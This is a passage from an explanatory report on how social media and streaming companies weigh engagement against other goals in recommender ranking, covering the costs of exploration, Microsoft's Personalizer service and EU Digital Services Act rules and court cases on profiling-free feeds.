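The summary is strong evidence about one decision, because it gives the fall in sessions as the reason for trying something else. Facebook's spokesman replied that the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. Both can be true, since sessions could have been one reason among several. After the veto, the company still launched a weaker version of the method, a ranking that used predicted survey answers.

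The first version might have done better in a longer test, since Facebook's own holdout had shown that demoting clickbait could reduce activity at first and raise it later. But Roose and colleagues describe only early tests of the stronger model, so its long-run effect on sessions is unknown.

Meta's later treatment of politics followed a similar course, though the evidence is second-hand. According to Social Media Today, documents obtained by the *Wall Street Journal* show that Meta cut political content from Facebook feeds, partly to revive growth in usage. The cut didn't raise engagement, and Meta gradually restored some of the content as engagement shifted.

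Fear of political backlash may have been another obstacle. Several employees told the *New York Times* that they often had to show that a proposal wouldn't anger powerful partisans or slow Facebook's growth. One proposal was a model for demoting "hate bait", posts that break no rule but attract a flood of hateful comments. Two people said Facebook restricted the model to groups after its policy team found that using it on pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, disputed their account, saying that the model could punish publishers for their followers' comments and that people could sabotage a page by filling it with toxic ones. Both are real weaknesses, so it is hard to tell how much politics mattered.

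Companies also have a reasonable defence of engagement ranking. Stray, who has spent years looking for alternatives, accepts that people who return to a product for months or years probably get something out of it. Long tests support engagement ranking over a chronological feed, too. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the service had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Two years later, a three-month test found a 20% fall. If people had only needed time to adjust to the new feed, the loss should have shrunk.

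The defence justifies keeping engagement in the formula, but not leaving other evidence out, since Facebook's users were more active over two years with the quality terms than without them. Some people also return only out of habit. A company that cares only about retention has good reason to adopt any survey or quality score that raises it, as Meta did with its interest survey for Reels. The conflict is greatest when people would welcome a change that helps them spend less time on a service, because that change looks like a failure by the usual launch criteria.

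### The price of exploratory traffic

*Where to Explore* (Chen and Hegde, 2025) measured the losses from exploration on a streaming service with over 100 million monthly users. They browse with a television remote, see only a few rows of titles, rarely search, and expect to find something good near the top.

Chen and Hegde looked for a part of the home page that many people reach but where little viewing starts. They chose a row that is visible in about 10% of sessions and accounts for about 1% of the page's engagement. They named it "Something Completely Different" and filled it with suitable titles drawn at random.

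For comparison, another group of users saw random titles mixed into the main "Recommended for You" row. Chen and Hegde chose the number of random titles so that the same 1% of engagement was at risk. For example, if the row accounted for 20% of engagement, random titles would take up 5% of its positions. A control group saw no random titles.

In a later test, the service used data from the random row to find better recommendations. For any two titles A and B, it measured how much people who had watched A engaged with B when B appeared in the random row. It then suggested the best matches to other people who had watched A. The table gives the results of both tests, with the probability of a difference at least that large if the change had no effect.

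| Change | Effect on engagement | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles among the recommendations | −0.13% | 43% |
| Separate row of random titles | +0.28% | 6% |
| Suggestions built from the random row's data | +0.94% | Under 0.1% |

Neither placement clearly raised or lowered engagement. The figures imply a 95% range for the change in engagement of about −0.45% to +0.19% for mixing random titles into the recommendations, and about −0.01% to +0.57% for the separate row. Placement probably matters, though, because a gap this large between the two would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the three groups were of equal size.

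The 0.94% gain is large for an experiment that cost little or nothing. But the control group had no equivalent extra source of suggestions. A similar table of matches built from ordinary viewing might also have helped, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from randomness.

Other companies have also measured small losses. Google's reserved slot reduced viewing time by 0.12%, and YouTube's Online Matching reduced satisfied engagement by about 0.004%, averaged over all users. Losses this small do not explain well why a company would avoid exploration entirely, but they help explain why companies limit it to one slot, a row far down the page, or 1% or 2% of traffic, since a wider rollout would increase the losses.

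Launch rules also discourage exploration. Chen and Hegde remove or relocate an exploratory row if it significantly reduces engagement. This protects users from bad placements, but the decision is based on the lost engagement and leaves out the later value of the data. A row that lowered engagement by 0.2% would fail even if its data later raised engagement by 0.9%.

Estimating uncertainty also takes extra resources, though Google's neural linear bandit and Meta's epinet have reduced the amount needed. Chen and Hegde also find it hard to control precisely how much a Thompson sampler explores, which is a problem for a company that has set a strict limit on losses from exploration.

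Exploration can also interfere with other parts of a system, as Twitter found with its inflated click rates and YouTube Music with its boost for new releases. The evidence is good because it comes from engineers describing their own systems. The problem mainly affects exploration inside a ranking formula. A separate row of random titles avoids it because no other component uses the row's scores.

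### Microsoft's Personalizer

Companies that didn't want to build their own bandit could use Microsoft's Azure AI Personalizer. It took a list of options and a description of the situation, and returned a ranking with a probability for each option. The customer's app then reported a reward for what happened. Microsoft stopped letting customers create new Personalizer resources on 20 September 2023 and set the service's retirement for 1 October 2026, according to its *Personalizer frequently asked questions*.

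The page gives no reason for the closure, and MSPoweruser's *Microsoft is retiring several Azure AI Services* reports that Microsoft gave none for the whole group of closures, which included Metrics Advisor, a tool for spotting anomalies in data. The closure is therefore not evidence that contextual bandits had failed, and Spotify deployed a new one in 2025. But it did remove a ready-made option for companies without their own machine learning teams.

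Microsoft told customers that its Personalizer service needed a few thousand rewards before it ranked options effectively. A small shop making 100 recommendations a day would have needed about a month to supply 3,000. Changing some settings erased what the model had learned. Customers could train Personalizer to imitate their app's existing choices, but in that mode it could never outperform those choices.

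Microsoft also told customers with poor results to check that the reward accurately captured the value of each choice. The product handled uncertainty about how users would respond, but left it entirely to customers to define the objective.

### What European law requires

Companies might adopt these methods if the law required them to. The law that comes closest is the European Union's Digital Services Act. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These companies must assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of services subject to these rules.

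Article 38 of the Act requires each of these platforms to offer, for every recommender, at least one version that doesn't use profiling. Under Article 27, people must be able to directly and easily find and select the version they prefer. Article 25 prohibits manipulative design.

Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their interests or preferences. This covers ordinary engagement ranking, and almost certainly also covers a system that keeps a posterior over what each person wants or predicts each person's survey answers. Article 38 therefore lets people avoid having a platform model their preferences, but doesn't give them a right to a better model. The alternative is often a chronological feed, which may contain more untrustworthy posts unless the platform keeps its quality scores. Article 38 allows those scores because they describe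 posts, not people.

Amazon challenged its obligations under the EU's Digital Services Act, arguing among other things that Article 38 would stop customers from easily finding the products most likely to interest them. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court replied that Amazon could still offer profiled recommendations, and that dissatisfied customers could switch back to them. The court accepted that Article 38 limits a marketplace's freedom of expression, but upheld the article. Amazon has appealed.

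The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Netherlands because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to a profiled feed after they had chosen another. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the October 2025 ruling, in which the Amsterdam District Court found that making people choose repeatedly "leads to choice fatigue". The court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice and to make the option easier to reach.

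Meta told the court that the work would take at least six to twelve months. It introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though around 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March. The engineering was evidently less of an obstacle than Meta had said.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) but didn't settle what the Act requires. The judges noted that Meta had stopped contesting the breach for that appeal, while planning to contest it in separate proceedings. They doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, and Meta took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in May. According to Peers, EU courts have not yet decided whether private groups can enforce the Act in this way.

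The European Commission has gone further and criticised engagement ranking itself, though so far only in preliminary findings, which companies can contest before any final decision. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (July 2026) names Meta's highly personalised recommenders alongside infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) reports that the Commission wants the recommender to be "less engagement-oriented", and calls the legal basis contestable. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* notes a similar finding against TikTok in February 2026.

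In November 2026 the European Commission objected to TikTok's "For You" feed because it recommends more of whatever a person interacts with, even when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* calls this a "rabbit hole" effect. More accurate predictions of what people will watch could make the effect worse, so the complaint is about the feed's objective. This was the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok, and none had yet had far-reaching consequences for the company, according to *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), an article by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie.

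None of these binding rules requires a platform to ask people what they want. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closest. Under the guidelines, platforms should prioritize signals that children provide deliberately, and use signals inferred from engagement only when that is in the child's best interests. The 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) adds that children should be able to reset their feeds. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Europe Unveils New Evidence-Based Guidelines to Advance Safer Platform Design for Minors* gives survey answers and chosen topics as examples of deliberate signals, and says that children's feedback should have a lasting effect on their feeds.

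The guidelines are not binding, but they will influence how the Commission judges whether platforms protect minors as the Act requires. They don't address adults' feeds. The Knight-Georgetown Institute has asked the Commission for technical guidance on which deliberate signals to use. Platforms would also have to decide how to combine these signals and what to do about children who never provide any.

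The law relies mainly on adults to choose for themselves, but few people use controls. The European Commission (2025) notes in the guidelines that users tend not to change default settings. In August 2025 it was still trying to find out how much people use the options the Act gives them, and invited bids for research into how often they switch to a feed without profiling or give explicit feedback.
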